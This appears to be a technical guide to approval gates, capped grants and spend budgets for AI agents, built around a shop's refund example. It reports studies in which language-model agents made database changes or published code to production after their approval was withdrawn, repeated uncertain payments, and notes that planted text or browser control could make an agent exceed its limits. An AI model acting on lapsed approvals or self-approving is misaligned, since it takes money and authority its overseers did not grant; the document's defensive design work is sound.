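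An outside payment provider may not support such reservations. The shop could still send all refunds through its own gate, including those that employees issue by phone, and lock the order while the gate checks the approval and waits for the provider's response. The employee's $60 refund would then have to wait, and the agent's refund couldn't be based on the old balance. But the shop can't combine its own database update and the provider's payment into one atomic operation, so a crash at the wrong moment would still leave it unclear whether the refund went through.

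### Approval failures in released products

Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories in which an approval or a similar permission failed to cover what an agent product then did. Thirteen concern OpenClaw, two concern Cursor, and two concern Claude Code. The vendors have fixed all 17.

In twelve of them, the missing property was binding. The product's record or display of the approval omitted something that mattered, such as the command's arguments, the directory or the machine, although nothing had changed between the approval and the action. In one, a user chose to always allow a specific command, and the product then allowed the same program with other arguments. This is as if a manager approved a $180 refund on order 1001 and the shop recorded only "refunds: approved".

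In the other five, something changed after the approval, and the product acted on the approval anyway. For example, someone had rewritten a script or edited a configuration entry, or an administrator had tightened the policy while an action was waiting. Three of these five involved outside facts, such as the contents of the script, that a commit-time policy would have to list to prevent the same failure.

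The 17 advisories don't show how common such failures are. Santos-Grueiro chose them by rules fixed in advance, left out four debatable ones, and classified the failures himself. A language model applying the same rules matched 18 of his 21 decisions about which to include.

Agent benchmarks can also miss this problem. Santos-Grueiro took three retail tasks from τ-bench and added a permission that its owner withdrew just before the agent's first change to the database. Gemma 4 31B, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each ran every task once, and in all twelve runs the agent made a change without permission. The official scorer, which checks only the final database, gave all twelve runs full credit.

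### Can the agent notice the change itself?

The shop wouldn't need a check at commit if the agent stopped whenever an approval lapsed. In a larger study, Santos-Grueiro gave the same four models and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B 18 tasks that ended in a lasting change to a local service. The prompt allowed the change only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. After the agent had started preparing or writing the change, the owner withdrew the approval or altered one of the conditions. Depending on the run, the agent received no signal, a notice of the change, or a tool for checking the current status.

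The table shows the runs in which the agent completed the task by making an unauthorized change, on services that didn't enforce the rule. Each model had 36 runs per column, but Anthropic's API refused some of Fable's, so Fable's row includes only the runs the API answered.

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
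| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

The results in the first column are partly due to the design. When the owner withdrew the approval itself, the agent couldn't find out with its ordinary tools, so any agent that finished the task broke the rule. But agents could have discovered 14 of the other changes with those tools, and the models still went ahead in many of these cases. The proportion ranged from 6 of the 11 cases that Fable answered to 13 of 14 for Gemma.

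A notice worked well for the three strongest models. Qwen often sent its change together with the preparation step, before a notice could arrive. The status tool helped only if the agent used it. GPT checked after the change in 34 of 36 runs, Sonnet in 12 and Qwen in none.

A separate test gave the model an explicit flag that a required fact was no longer valid, so it didn't need to check. Qwen still went ahead in 207 of 215 cases. GPT did so in only 4, but it also refused all 54 harmless cases. The test allowed only committing or aborting, so GPT could not recheck the facts as it could in a real shop.

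Even an attentive agent may have no chance to react when something changes while its request awaits approval. LangChain's approval software shows the agent the current state when it requests a change, accepts the approval later, and then runs the stored call without giving the model another turn. In 23 runs where the owner changed something during that wait, all 28 of the agent's requested changes went through without authority. With CommitGate, none did. The shop should therefore rely on the gate to stop wrong refunds, and notify the agent of changes so that it can propose the right refund sooner.

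### Publishing code after a withdrawn approval

In the coding tests, the five models worked in OpenHands, an open platform for software agents. They had to fix old bugs in Requests, a Python library, then test the code and publish it to production. If they lost approval for production, their instructions were to publish to a staging area, for which they had separate approval.

GPT, Fable and Sonnet each had four runs in which the owner silently withdrew the production approval after the agent had read it. When the publishing service checked only that the code and target were unchanged, all twelve runs published to production without approval, and the code passed its tests each time. When the service also checked the approval at commit, eleven runs published to staging instead and one stopped. All twelve publications with a valid approval still passed this check.

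The agents recovered well partly because their instructions named the fallback. A support agent might also need to be told to look up the order again after a refusal and propose the amount still owed. Qwen and Gemma published in only 2 of their 32 runs, mostly because they failed to finish the job, so their results show little about recovery.

### Costs and exclusions

CommitGate added between 0.17 and 0.63 milliseconds to the first check compared with a simpler program that enforced the same policy. The complete path, including the reservation, took about 47 to 57 milliseconds, with an average difference of less than one millisecond between the two programs. These times are negligible compared with an hour's wait for a manager.

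Lapsed approvals cause the shop more trouble than the checks do. When sixteen workers tried to change the same record at once, one succeeded and the other fifteen failed because its change had made their version number out of date. An approval can also lapse without any outside change. In another test, each of the five models requested two changes to one ticket together, and an approver accepted both. Carrying out the first made the second approval stale. A manager who approves refunds of $60 and $120 on the same order would have this problem if both approvals referred to the same version. One solution is to present both amounts in a single request.

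Reservations with very short lifetimes can also fail. When one program ran all sixteen workers, the median delay between issue and use was 342 milliseconds, and almost no reservation with a lifetime of 100 milliseconds arrived in time. With a separate program for each worker, about 95% did. The lifetime has to exceed the normal delay, but any extra time also extends the period in which a withdrawal has no effect.

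The unauthorized changes fell to zero partly because the protected services and the judge of the results applied the same rule. Santos-Grueiro's machine-checked proofs of the rule cover a model of the system, not the Python programs. The tests did not include failures of the approval service or long periods of heavy load. Pooled evidence appeared only in cases he constructed.

The guarantee doesn't cover dishonest or compromised approval services, actions that bypass the protected service, information that has already leaked, or any fact that the policy doesn't list. If the shop's policy lists earlier refunds but not replacement lamps, an employee can send three new lamps at 9:47 and the gate will still pay the $180.

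## How can a grant be limited to an amount or a resource?

Suppose the manager has approved a refund of exactly $180 on order 1001, and the customer then offers to keep a lamp that is only scratched and accept $150 instead. The approval doesn't cover the new amount, so the agent has to propose the new refund and the manager has to review it. With a capped grant, she sets limits once and the agent may choose any action within them. The limits therefore have to exclude every refund she would reject, including ones she never thought about.

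### The dimensions of a cap

| Limit | For order 1001 | What the agent could do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Refund | Cancel the order or change its address |
| Resource | Order 1001 | Refund any other order |
| Recipient | The card that paid | Send the money to a new card |
| Currency | US dollars | Refund 180 units of a more valuable currency |
| Amount per action | At most $180 | Refund the full $240 |
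| Total amount | At most $180 in all | Issue several refunds of $180 |
| Number of uses | One | Split the total into many small refunds |
| Expiry | 15 minutes | Use the grant weeks later |

Code can check most of these limits using only the grant, the request and a clock. Limits on the total amount and the number of uses also depend on earlier refunds, so the gate must record those. The next section explains how to keep that record correct when several requests arrive at once.

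At 9:45 the manager might create this grant:

```
{
  "grantId": "grant-88",
  "agent": "support-agent",
  "action": "refund",
  "order": "1001",
  "destination": "card_3f7",
  "currency": "USD",
  "maxAmountCents": 18000,
  "maxUses": 1,
  "expiresAt": "2026-10-07T10:00:00Z"
}
```

Because the grant can be used only once, its limit on a single refund also caps the total, so it needs no separate total limit. The table shows how the gate would treat five calls made before 10:00, all for refunds to the card used for the original payment. For each of the first four, the grant is still unused.

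| Call | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| $180 on order 1001 | Allow | Every condition holds |
| $150 on order 1001 | Allow | The amount is below the maximum |
| $180 on order 1002 | Refuse | Wrong order |
| 180 euros on order 1001 | Refuse | Wrong currency |
| $30 on order 1001, after a refund of $150 | Refuse | The agent has used the grant |

The gate should reject a refund in euros instead of converting it, because conversion would make the cap depend on the day's exchange rate. A gate that ignored the currency would also allow a refund of 180 Kuwaiti dinars, which is worth more than $500.

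The $30 refund would have kept the total at $180. If the shop wants to allow such corrections, it can replace the single-use limit with a limit on the total, but then the agent could also pay out the $180 in eighteen refunds of $10.

The $180 cap covers the $150 call, but an exact approval of $180 wouldn't. Because the cap leaves the amount to the agent, the manager must decide whether she could accept any refund up to $180. With an exact approval, she would only have to decide whether $180 is right. If the photographs show two broken lamps, the customer is owed $120, but the cap still lets the agent pay $180.

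### Constraint fields in the Agent Auth Protocol

A shop could invent its own grant format, as above, but then only its own gate would understand it. In *Agent Auth Protocol*, de Campos and Engida define a shared format. Each agent registers with a server under its own identity and receives grants for named capabilities, such as "refund". A grant can carry constraints on the capability's inputs. The grant for order 1001 might look like this:

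```
{
  "capability": "refund",
  "status": "active",
  "constraints": {
    "order": "1001",
    "destination": "card_3f7",
    "currency": "USD",
    "amountCents": { "min": 1, "max": 18000 }
  },
  "expires_at": "2026-10-07T10:00:00Z"
}
```

If a constraint is a plain value, such as "USD", the agent must supply exactly that value. The other constraints use the operators "max", "min", "in" (a list of permitted values) and "not_in" (a list of forbidden values). The minimum of one cent excludes negative amounts, which a badly written payment program might treat as a charge to the customer.

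Constraints can refer only to top-level inputs. If the refund tool takes the currency and amount in a nested object, as in the authorization details shown earlier, the grant can't set a maximum on the amount. The shop would have to give the tool separate top-level fields for the currency and amount.

Both the agent and the server can propose limits, and the tighter one applies. If the agent asks for up to $180 and the shop's policy caps such grants at $150, the grant allows up to $150. The server must not grant more than the agent requested without a new approval. It must also reject any operator it doesn't recognize, because ignoring an unknown limit could give the agent more authority than anyone intended.

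A grant with no constraints allows any valid input, so forgetting to set limits has the same effect as choosing not to. Constraints also can't limit the number of uses, because their keys are the names of the capability's inputs and the number of earlier refunds isn't one. The shop would have to count uses in its own code.

The service has to compare the arguments with the constraints before it runs a capability. If the agent requests $240 and the limit is lower, the service returns an error, which can list the limit and the requested amount. These details help an honest agent correct its request, but they also show a misled agent exactly how much it can still obtain.

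A separate payment service may not have the limit to check. The protocol lets the service send the agent's token to the authorization server, which returns the agent's active grants. But the response includes only each capability's name and status, not the constraints. The service can therefore confirm that the agent may issue refunds, but not that the grant is limited to order 1001 and $180. Either the service needs another way to get the constraints, or the refund has to go through a server that has them.

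A grant's limits can also go unchecked if a developer has agents call an existing web address directly instead of the standard endpoint. Better Auth's *Agent Auth* documentation warns that the software can verify the agent's token on that route but doesn't check the constraints, so a client can bypass the limits unless the developer adds that check. The implementation comes from the team that maintains the official ones, and Better Auth marks it as not yet stable.

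The person who approves a grant should be hard for the agent to imitate. An agent that controls the manager's browser could open the approval page, let the browser fill in her password and click "approve". For capabilities that can change data, de Campos and Engida therefore require either a physical check, such as a fingerprint or hardware key, or approval through a separate channel.

### Authorization details and Rego policies

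The authorization details that Lodderstedt and colleagues defined for OAuth can also carry a cap, because they can include an order, a currency and an amount. But an amount of 180.00 in an entry could mean that the payment service should allow exactly $180 or anything up to $180, so the two services have to agree on the meaning when they define the entry type. Zehavi (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling*, proposes a standard way to publish descriptions of entry types, so that the agent's software can look up what a refund entry should contain. The draft also adds an error for requests with too little detail.

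Other drafts put a small program in place of the fields. In *Agent Operation Authorization*, Liu, Zhu and Krishnan (2026) have the agent propose a policy in Rego. Their example comes from a shopping agent whose user has asked for something cheap:

```
package agent
allow { input.transaction.amount <= 50.0 }
```

The authorization server describes the policy to the user in ordinary words. If the user agrees, the server registers the policy and issues a token with the policy's identifier. The shop's server (the resource server in OAuth) evaluates the policy when the agent makes a request.

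In the example, the user agrees to "Add items under $50 to cart" during a promotion that ends at 23:59. The policy is broader. It also allows items priced at exactly $50, doesn't specify a currency or the cart, and sets no limit on the number of items. The token expires at 23:59, which enforces the deadline, but the other limits depend on checks elsewhere. A user who read only the description would have no reason to suspect a difference, and the agent that may have misunderstood the request also wrote the policy. The authorization server could prevent this mismatch by generating the description from the policy.

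The March revision of Liu's *Agent Operation Authorization* (2026) expired on 17 September. An earlier version of the draft, in the IETF's archive, used fields instead of a Rego policy and included a limit of one use (`"usage_limit": 1`). A Rego policy can apply the same limit only if the resource server counts earlier purchases and supplies the number, because evaluating a policy doesn't record anything.

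*AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a newer draft from an overlapping team, puts the Rego policy inside OAuth's authorization details. The resource server still evaluates the policy against each request. In the IETF's *AAP for OAuth 2.0* (2026), the token carries a different kind of limit, a list of actions that need a person's approval. The resource server or the software that coordinates the agents has to enforce that list.

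Rego can express conditions that the Agent Auth constraints can't, such as a higher limit for orders that the warehouse has marked as damaged. But the shop gains little from this for a refund limit, and a manager who can easily read "max: 18000" may not be able to read Rego.

Whichever format the shop chooses, the component that checks the limit must receive the refund call's actual arguments and be able to block the refund. The agent's own program can check early to avoid a failed call, but the check that enforces the limit should happen at the payment service, or at the shop's gate if the gate holds the only credential that can issue refunds.

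### Delegating part of a grant

The support agent might delegate the refund for one lamp to a sub-agent, a second agent that only issues refunds. The sub-agent needs $60 on order 1001 for about five minutes, so the support agent should pass on only that much of its $180 grant. Narrowing a grant when delegating it is called attenuation. A delegated grant may lower the amount, shorten the time or remove actions, but it may never exceed its parent.

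Birgisson, Politz and colleagues introduced an influential way to enforce such limits in *Macaroons* (2014). A macaroon is a credential with a list of conditions, called caveats, and a signature that covers them. The signature is made with an HMAC, which uses a secret key to compute a fingerprint of a text. Nobody can compute the fingerprint without the key or recover the key from the fingerprint.

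The payment service starts with a secret root key K and computes the first signature from an identifier. Each new caveat then uses the previous signature as its key:

s₀ = HMAC(K, "grant-88")

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "order = 1001")

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "amount ≤ 180 USD")

s₃ = HMAC(s₂, "amount ≤ 60 USD")

The payment service gives the support agent the first two caveats and s₂. To delegate, the support agent adds the third caveat, computes s₃ and passes the caveats and s₃, but not s₂, to the sub-agent. It can do this without contacting the service. When the sub-agent requests a refund, the service recomputes the chain from K, compares the result with s₃ and checks the request against every caveat.

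The sub-agent can't remove the $60 limit because it would need s₂ to produce a valid signature for the shorter list. It can add "amount ≤ 500 USD", but the service would still check the other two limits. Adding a caveat therefore can't expand what the credential allows.

This protection depends on the support agent keeping s₂ secret, and anyone who copies the sub-agent's macaroon can use it. The caveats alone also don't limit the total refunded. The support agent could give ten sub-agents a $60 macaroon each, and each refund would pass. A caveat can also require proof from another service, so the shop could use one to require a manager's approval for the refund.

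Narrowing takes more work with Rego policies. In Liu and colleagues' design, the authorization server checks that the new policy is a subset of the old one before one agent can delegate to another. This is easy for two numeric limits, where the server only checks that 60 is less than 180, but it can be very hard for two arbitrary programs, because the server has to establish that the new one never allows a request that the old one refuses. The resource server could avoid the problem by evaluating both policies and requiring both to allow the request, as it would with caveats.

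The Agent Auth Protocol doesn't yet support this kind of delegation. De Campos and Engida treat a sub-agent as part of its parent, with the same credentials and capabilities. A token can list fewer capabilities than the agent holds, but it can't lower a $180 limit to $60. According to the project's *Agent Auth Protocol* page, version 1.0 is published and a redesign for version 2.0 will cover grants for sub-agents.

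### The agent's ceiling and the user's rights

An agent may also work for several people with different authority. Suppose a shop lets its support agent issue refunds of up to $200, while a clerk may refund up to $50 and a supervisor up to $500. Under the intersection rule, the agent can do only what its own limit and its user's rights both allow. It can therefore refund up to $50 when it works for the clerk and up to $200 when it works for the supervisor.

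If the shop applied only the agent's ceiling, the clerk could ask the agent for a $200 refund that the clerk may not issue alone. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its own authority for someone who lacks it. If the shop applied only the user's rights, planted text could make the supervisor's agent refund $500, even though the shop caps agents at $200.

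The rule covers every dimension of the cap. Even if the supervisor is allowed to change the shop's bank account, the agent can't, because that action is outside its ceiling. The gate should apply the rule each time the agent makes a request, so that if a clerk loses the right to issue refunds at noon, the clerk's agent can't still issue them at one o'clock.

The shop has to decide who counts as the user. In a support chat the customer is typing, but customers have no right to issue refunds, so an agent limited to rights the customer also has could not issue any. The agent instead issues the refund under the shop's authority. The customer's login should still limit which orders the agent can reach, so that someone who writes about order 1001 can't get a refund on a stranger's order.

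### Cards, tokens and mandates

If the shop has no lamps left to replace the broken ones, its purchasing agent may need to spend $90 at a supplier. The shop can set a cap on the payment instrument, so that the card issuer or payment company enforces the limit even if the agent is misled.

Stripe's *Everything we announced at Sessions 2026* (2026) describes a service, previewed at its April conference, that lets a business issue single-use virtual cards to agents. A single-use card limits the number of purchases but not their size, so the shop should also set a $90 spending limit. Neither limit ensures that the agent buys the right lamps.

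Stripe also announced an agent wallet for Link, its service for storing payment methods. A person can let an agent pay, control it through spending approvals and see every purchase. Those approvals make the wallet closer to an approval gate than to a cap. For sellers, Stripe added support for agent payments through Shared Payment Tokens, which it launched in 2025. A buyer's software can restrict a token to one seller, an amount and a period, so a token for the lamp supplier would not work at another store.

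The Agent Payments Protocol, which Google announced in September 2025, uses signed statements called mandates to record what the user agreed to. In its original design, a cart mandate covers particular items at a particular price, much like an exact approval. An intent mandate is a capped grant that states the conditions under which the agent may buy while the user is away, such as "three lamps of this model for at most $90". A mandate stops a purchase only if the seller or the payment company checks it before taking the money.

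### Standing grants

With grants like the one for order 1001, a manager still has to make a decision for every complaint. A standing grant would cover later complaints too. For example, the shop could let the agent issue refunds of up to $50 to the card used for the purchase, on orders from the last 30 days, until the end of the month.

AWS calls this persistent trust. Its *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* accepts it for routine operations but recommends tying every such grant to a specific command, resource or "parameter shape", meaning a pattern the arguments must match. The refund grant above follows this advice because it fixes the destination, the age of the order and the maximum amount. AWS advises against wildcard grants, such as one for "all refunds", because they effectively remove human oversight from a whole class of operations.

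If the shop handles 40 small refunds a day and a review costs $2, as in the earlier example, the standing grant saves $80 a day. But an agent that goes wrong on the first day of a 30-day month and keeps issuing 40 refunds a day at the $50 limit could pay out 40 × 30 × $50, or $60,000, before the grant expires. If the grant also had a total limit of $1,000 a day and an employee read the list of refunds every morning, the shop would probably notice after losing $1,000 to $2,000.

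The total limit and fast detection therefore protect the shop more than the limit on each refund does. Per-action approval lets a person see each case, but AWS warns that sending everything to reviewers leads to approvals without real review. The standing grant with a daily total seems better for the $35 refunds, while the $180 refund still justifies having the manager look at the photographs.

AWS also recommends making grants revocable and recording them for audit. Higher-risk operations should either be ineligible for persistent trust or need fresh confirmation at set intervals. The interval matters because a standing grant can stay in force after the reason for it no longer applies. If the shop shortens its return period from 30 days to 14, the old grant continues to allow refunds on orders more than 14 days old until someone changes it.

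The Agent Auth Protocol partly automates this. An expired agent can become active again, but only with the default capabilities of the device or program it runs on, and it has to request any wider authority again. The shop should keep refunds out of the defaults, or the agent will regain the authority to issue them without a new decision.

### When an agent exceeds its instructions

Suppose the shop tells its purchasing agent to pay a lamp supplier no more than $180, and the agent wires $1,800. If the limit is only in the prompt, the bank receives a request with valid credentials and can't tell that the payment exceeds the limit. The law firm Goodwin explains in *Authorizing Agentic Payments* that under US law, the customer rather than the bank generally bears the loss.

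| Payment | Main rule | When the agent exceeds its instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic transfer from a consumer's account | Regulation E | The law presumes the transfer was authorized if the consumer gave the agent credentials to make payments |
| Purchase on a consumer's credit card | Regulation Z | The payment is authorized if the agent had actual, implied or apparent authority, which arguably covers this case |
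| Commercial payment order, or any wire | Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code | The payment generally binds the customer if the bank followed an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith |

An agent has apparent authority when outsiders can reasonably infer that authority from what the principal has done. A consumer who gives an agent the card may give a seller reason to believe the agent is allowed to use it, whatever the consumer told the agent in private.

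The shop's wire falls under Article 4A. If the shop and its bank agreed that a valid key and signature are enough, and the agent supplied both, the shop probably has to bear the $1,800 loss. The instruction in the prompt doesn't protect the shop, because it wasn't part of the agreement with the bank.

A limit at the bank gives the shop better protection. The bank might agree to refuse any payment above $180 from the agent's credential unless a second person confirms it. That would normally stop the $1,800 payment. If the bank paid anyway, the shop could argue that the bank had broken its own procedure, which is one of the exceptions Goodwin mentions. Article 4A also requires the bank to have followed any written agreement or instruction from the customer that restricts which payment orders it accepts.

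The other exception is that a user who has withdrawn the agent's authority should tell both the agent and the bank, because the bank would otherwise keep accepting the agent's credentials.

Consumers have somewhat more room to dispute credit card purchases. Regulation Z lets them dispute goods they did not accept or the seller did not deliver as agreed, and in practice the seller bears the loss. A lamp shop that sells to customers' agents may therefore face disputes from customers who simply dislike what their agent chose.

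The law is less settled between a user and the company that provides the agent. Courts have to look at what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist. Goodwin describes an agent that books a connecting flight within all of the user's stated limits but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The booking stays under the price cap, but the user can still argue that a usable ticket was an implied condition.

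Visa requires companies that provide such agents to verify the user's instruction, enforce controls that match what the user delegated, and keep records of each transaction. Following these rules can protect a provider from Visa's penalties, but users can still sue it for exceeding their authority. Goodwin therefore advises providers to specify amounts, sellers and timing precisely, and to state how much discretion the agent has over anything the user left open.

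## How does a total limit hold across retries, parallel calls and sub-agents?

Suppose the shop's standing grant allows refunds of up to $50 each and $500 a day in total. By 3 p.m. the agent has refunded $430. Two customers write at almost the same moment, and two copies of the agent each request a $45 refund, one on order 1004 and one on order 1005. The remaining $70 is enough for either refund but not both.

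### Why a signed grant can't keep count

If the gate checks the total and then pays, both refunds can go through:

| Step | Order 1004 | Order 1005 | Paid today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gate reads $430 and finds $70 left | | $430 |
| 2 | | Gate reads $430 and finds $70 left | $430 |
| 3 | Gate pays $45 | | $475 |
| 4 | | Gate pays $45 | $520 |

Programmers call this a race condition. Each check was right when it ran, but the shop has still gone $20 over its limit.

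To enforce a total limit, the shop needs a record that changes with every payment, and every copy of the gate has to use the same record. A signature on the grant can't enforce the total, because it only proves that a manager set a limit of $500 and remains valid no matter how many refunds the agent has issued. Adding a field for the money left wouldn't fix this, because the agent could present an older copy of the grant with a higher number.

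*Bounded Capability Receipts and Durable Spend Control for Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) combines a signed grant with such a record. The draft is an individual, experimental proposal to the IETF from Schrock's company, EMILIA Protocol, not a standard. The steps below follow the August revision, but a September revision changes one of them.

### Reserve, execute and commit

The record stores the total budget, the amount consumed and the amount reserved for payments in progress. The agent can spend only what remains:

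remaining = total − consumed − reserved

At all times, reserved + consumed ≤ total. Each refund goes through three steps:

1. **Reserve.** The store checks that the grant is valid, that it hasn't seen this operation's identifier before, and that the amount is positive and no greater than the remaining budget. It then adds the amount to "reserved" and gives the gate a secret reservation token. All of this happens in one database transaction, so no other request can change the budget partway through.
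2. **Execute.** The gate sends the refund to the payment service.
3. **Commit.** The gate presents the token and reports the outcome, and the store moves the amount from "reserved" to "consumed".

Here are the two refunds again, with order 1004 reaching the store first:

| Event | Consumed | Reserved | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $430 | $0 | $70 |
| Order 1004 reserves $45 | $430 | $45 | $25 |
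| Order 1005 requests $45, and the store refuses | $430 | $45 | $25 |
| The gate pays and commits order 1004 | $475 | $0 | $25 |

If order 1005 had arrived first, the store would have refused order 1004 instead. In a relational database, one statement can do both the check and the change, with amounts in cents:

```
UPDATE budget
SET reserved = reserved + 4500
WHERE id = 'refunds-2026-10-07'
  AND consumed + reserved + 4500 <= total;
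```

The gate can proceed if the statement changes a row. If no row changes, the remaining budget is too small. The same transaction must also save the operation's identifier, or a repeated request could reserve the money twice.

The gate should reserve money for a refund after a manager approves it, just before paying. If pending refunds held reservations, ten requests of $50 would tie up the whole day's budget, even if the manager later rejected them all.

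This part of the design is low-risk because it relies on ordinary database transactions. The complete protocol is much less proven. Schrock reports tests by the same team but no independent implementation or production use, and the prototype lacks several fields that the draft requires. Other projects have built similar controls without implementing the draft. Cycles, for example, reserves an estimated amount before an agent's model call or tool call, then commits the actual usage or releases the reservation. Model calls need an estimate because their cost isn't known in advance, but the amount of a refund is already known.

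### When the payment service doesn't reply

Suppose the gate reserves $45 for order 1004 and sends the refund to Stripe, but the connection drops before a reply arrives. Stripe may have paid the refund or never received the request. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) traces this uncertainty to a 1984 paper on remote procedure calls by Birrell and Nelson.

The shop has to decide what to do with the reserved $45:

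| | Stripe paid | Stripe didn't pay |
|---|---|---|
| Return $45 to the budget | The agent can spend another $70, for a real total of $545 | The budget is right |
| Charge $45 to the budget | The budget is right | The agent has $45 less for other customers today |

When the gate can't tell whether a refund went through, charging it to the budget can delay a legitimate refund, but restoring the amount to the budget can let total refunds exceed the limit. Schrock therefore requires the gate to commit the outcome as "indeterminate" and charge the full amount unless it can prove that the payment service never received the request. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a runtime for agents that applies much the same rule to resources such as tool calls and data transfers. The runtime releases a reservation if the work certainly never started, and charges the maximum if the outcome is unclear and no better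 measurement exists.

But the customer on order 1004 still needs an answer, and the budget record can't show whether the money arrived. The gate could send the refund again, but that might pay the customer twice. An idempotency key makes the repeat safe. The gate attaches this unique string to the request so the payment service can recognize another attempt at the same operation.

Stripe's *Idempotent requests* explains how version 1 of its API, which includes refunds, handles repeated requests. Once Stripe starts to execute a request, it saves the response under the request's idempotency key. If the gate repeats the request with the same key, it gets the saved response and Stripe doesn't pay again. If the original request never arrived, Stripe executes the repeat as a new request. Stripe also compares the parameters, so the gate can't accidentally use the key from a $45 refund to send $60.

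The gate should create the idempotency key and store it with the reservation before the first attempt. Stripe's software libraries can generate keys for their own automatic retries, but Stripe's *Advanced error handling* tells developers to store and reuse a key if retries span separate calls or a restart. An agent that calls the refund tool again makes a separate call. If the library generates a new key for that call, the key won't identify the second refund as a repeat.

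Idempotency keys have two limitations. First, Stripe may delete a key after 24 hours, and a retry with a deleted key can issue a new refund. Stripe therefore advises against retrying an unresolved request after that time, with either the old key or a new one. Second, if Stripe's server fails partway through a request and returns error 500, a retry with the same key returns the same error, even though the refund may have gone through.

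In both cases, a person or program has to look up the order's refunds at Stripe and check Stripe's event messages. This is easier if the gate put its own operation number in the refund's metadata. If these checks don't settle the question, Stripe recommends contacting its support before repeating the refund.

### When the shop can release a reservation

In the August revision, the budget stays reserved until the gate reports the outcome. If the gate crashes before then, the record shows a $45 reservation but not whether the request went out, so the program that cleans up after crashes would usually have to charge the budget, even when the gate crashed before sending anything.

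In the September revision, the store records that the gate is about to contact the payment service and moves the $45 to "consumed" in the same transaction, before the gate sends the request. This doesn't change the remaining budget, because the formula subtracts both amounts, but after a crash the shop can now tell whether the gate might have sent the request.

Each reservation also has a deadline for contacting the payment service. If the deadline passes and the store has no record of contact, the gate never sent the refund and can no longer send it under that reservation. The store can then return the $45 to the budget, but it keeps the operation's identifier so that no one can reuse it. If there is a record, the $45 still counts against the budget. A crash after the record is written but before the request is sent therefore uses up $45 of the shop's daily budget, even though the gate never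 sent the refund.

Under the September rule, the draft has no step that returns the $45 to the budget after contact with Stripe, even if Stripe clearly rejects the refund. Some refunds also fail later. According to Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments*, a customer's bank can take up to 30 days to return the money from a failed refund, and the shop then has to find another way to pay the customer. The lost budget matters only until midnight if the limit is daily, but a manager might need to issue a new grant to replace it if the limit is monthly.

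### When the agent asks again

Idempotency keys protect against repeated refunds only when the gate can identify the request as a repeat. After a timeout, an agent may propose the same refund as a new request, and the shop may then issue a new token or key for it.

Xu and colleagues tested how often this happens. They gave agents from three model families 282 high-risk actions, each with four kinds of uncertain outcome, and ran every combination three times. In 39.8% of the 10,152 runs, the agent requested an equivalent action again.

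| What the agent experienced | Runs with an equivalent second request |
|---|---|
| The confirmation got lost | 58% |
| The request timed out | 46% |
| The result was ambiguous | 31% |
| The task passed to another agent or restarted | 24% |

Every run included an uncertain outcome by design, so these figures don't measure how often agents repeat ordinary refunds. They still show that a shop can't rely on the model to prevent repeats.

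Single-use tokens didn't stop the repeated requests. The control that tracked only token identifiers rejected every used token but issued a new one for each of the 4,036 repeats. SUDP, an earlier design that ties a single-use grant to one exact operation, also issued new grants for the repeats.

Xu and colleagues' system, CapLease, keeps one lasting record for each combination of action and human confirmation. If the agent asks again after a timeout, CapLease finds the existing record and continues that attempt with the original idempotency key. In their tests, no repeated request led to a second payment. A plain server database with the same records and rules did equally well, so the protection came from the stored state, not the token's format.

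Stopping and restarting the programs in 12,000 test schedules also produced no duplicates as long as the outside service honored the key. When the service ignored the key, duplicates occurred. The shop's records alone can't prevent them, because the payment happens outside its database. The added steps took 0.92 milliseconds on average, so a shop has little reason to skip them for speed.

A standing grant makes repeats harder to recognize because no manager confirms each refund. Two $45 refunds on one order, to the same card, may be a repeat or separate refunds for two scratched lamps. Schrock's store would accept both if they had different operation identifiers. The September revision leaves it to each shop to add a rule against repeats or to include a unique value in the action, such as a claim number. That number should come from the shop's support system, because if the agent made up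 a new one for each attempt, a repeat would look like a separate refund.

Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent may also change its plan after a timeout. If the $180 refund on order 1001 gets no reply, the agent might request $45 four times instead, or switch to store credit. These requests differ from the original, so a key or a comparison of arguments wouldn't catch them. A hold already applies to further refunds and replacements while a request awaits a manager. It should also cover store credit and last until the shop knows whether the payment went through.

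Wix's *About Preventing Unintended Refunds* describes two safeguards in the website builder's payment software. Wix allows only one pending refund per charge. The shop can also state in a refund request how much it believes it has already refunded, and Wix rejects the request if the figure is wrong. After a $45 refund goes through with a stated earlier total of $0, an exact repeat fails because the real total is now $45. But if an agent looks up the new total and then requests another $45, the request will pass this check.

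Wix also explains why partial refunds need extra care. The payment service rejects refunds that total more than the customer paid. On a $240 order, this stops a repeated refund of $240 or $180, but not one of $45.

### Allowances for sub-agents

Each of the ten sub-agents in the previous section could stay within its $60 limit, and together they could still request $600 under a grant meant to allow $180.

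Schrock's solution is to take each sub-agent's allowance out of the parent's balance. Delegating $60 is itself an operation that the parent's budget pays for:

| Event | Support agent's remaining budget | Allowances given out |
|---|---|---|
| Start | $180 | $0 |
| Sub-agent A receives $60 | $120 | $60 |
| Sub-agent B receives $60 | $60 | $120 |
| Sub-agent C receives $60 | $0 | $180 |
| Sub-agent D requests $60, and the store refuses | $0 | $180 |

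The store reserves the $60, commits it with the outcome "delegated", and registers the new grant. The operation's record identifies that grant, so the same $60 can't fund two grants. If registration fails after the commit, the $60 stays consumed until someone resolves the failure. A program that returned the money automatically might do so just as a delayed registration succeeded, and the $60 would then be available twice.

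The drawback is that the draft has no step for returning unused money. If sub-agent A needs only $20, the other $40 stays in its allowance. Sub-agent B may then be unable to make a legitimate $80 refund, even though the shop meant to allow $180 in total.

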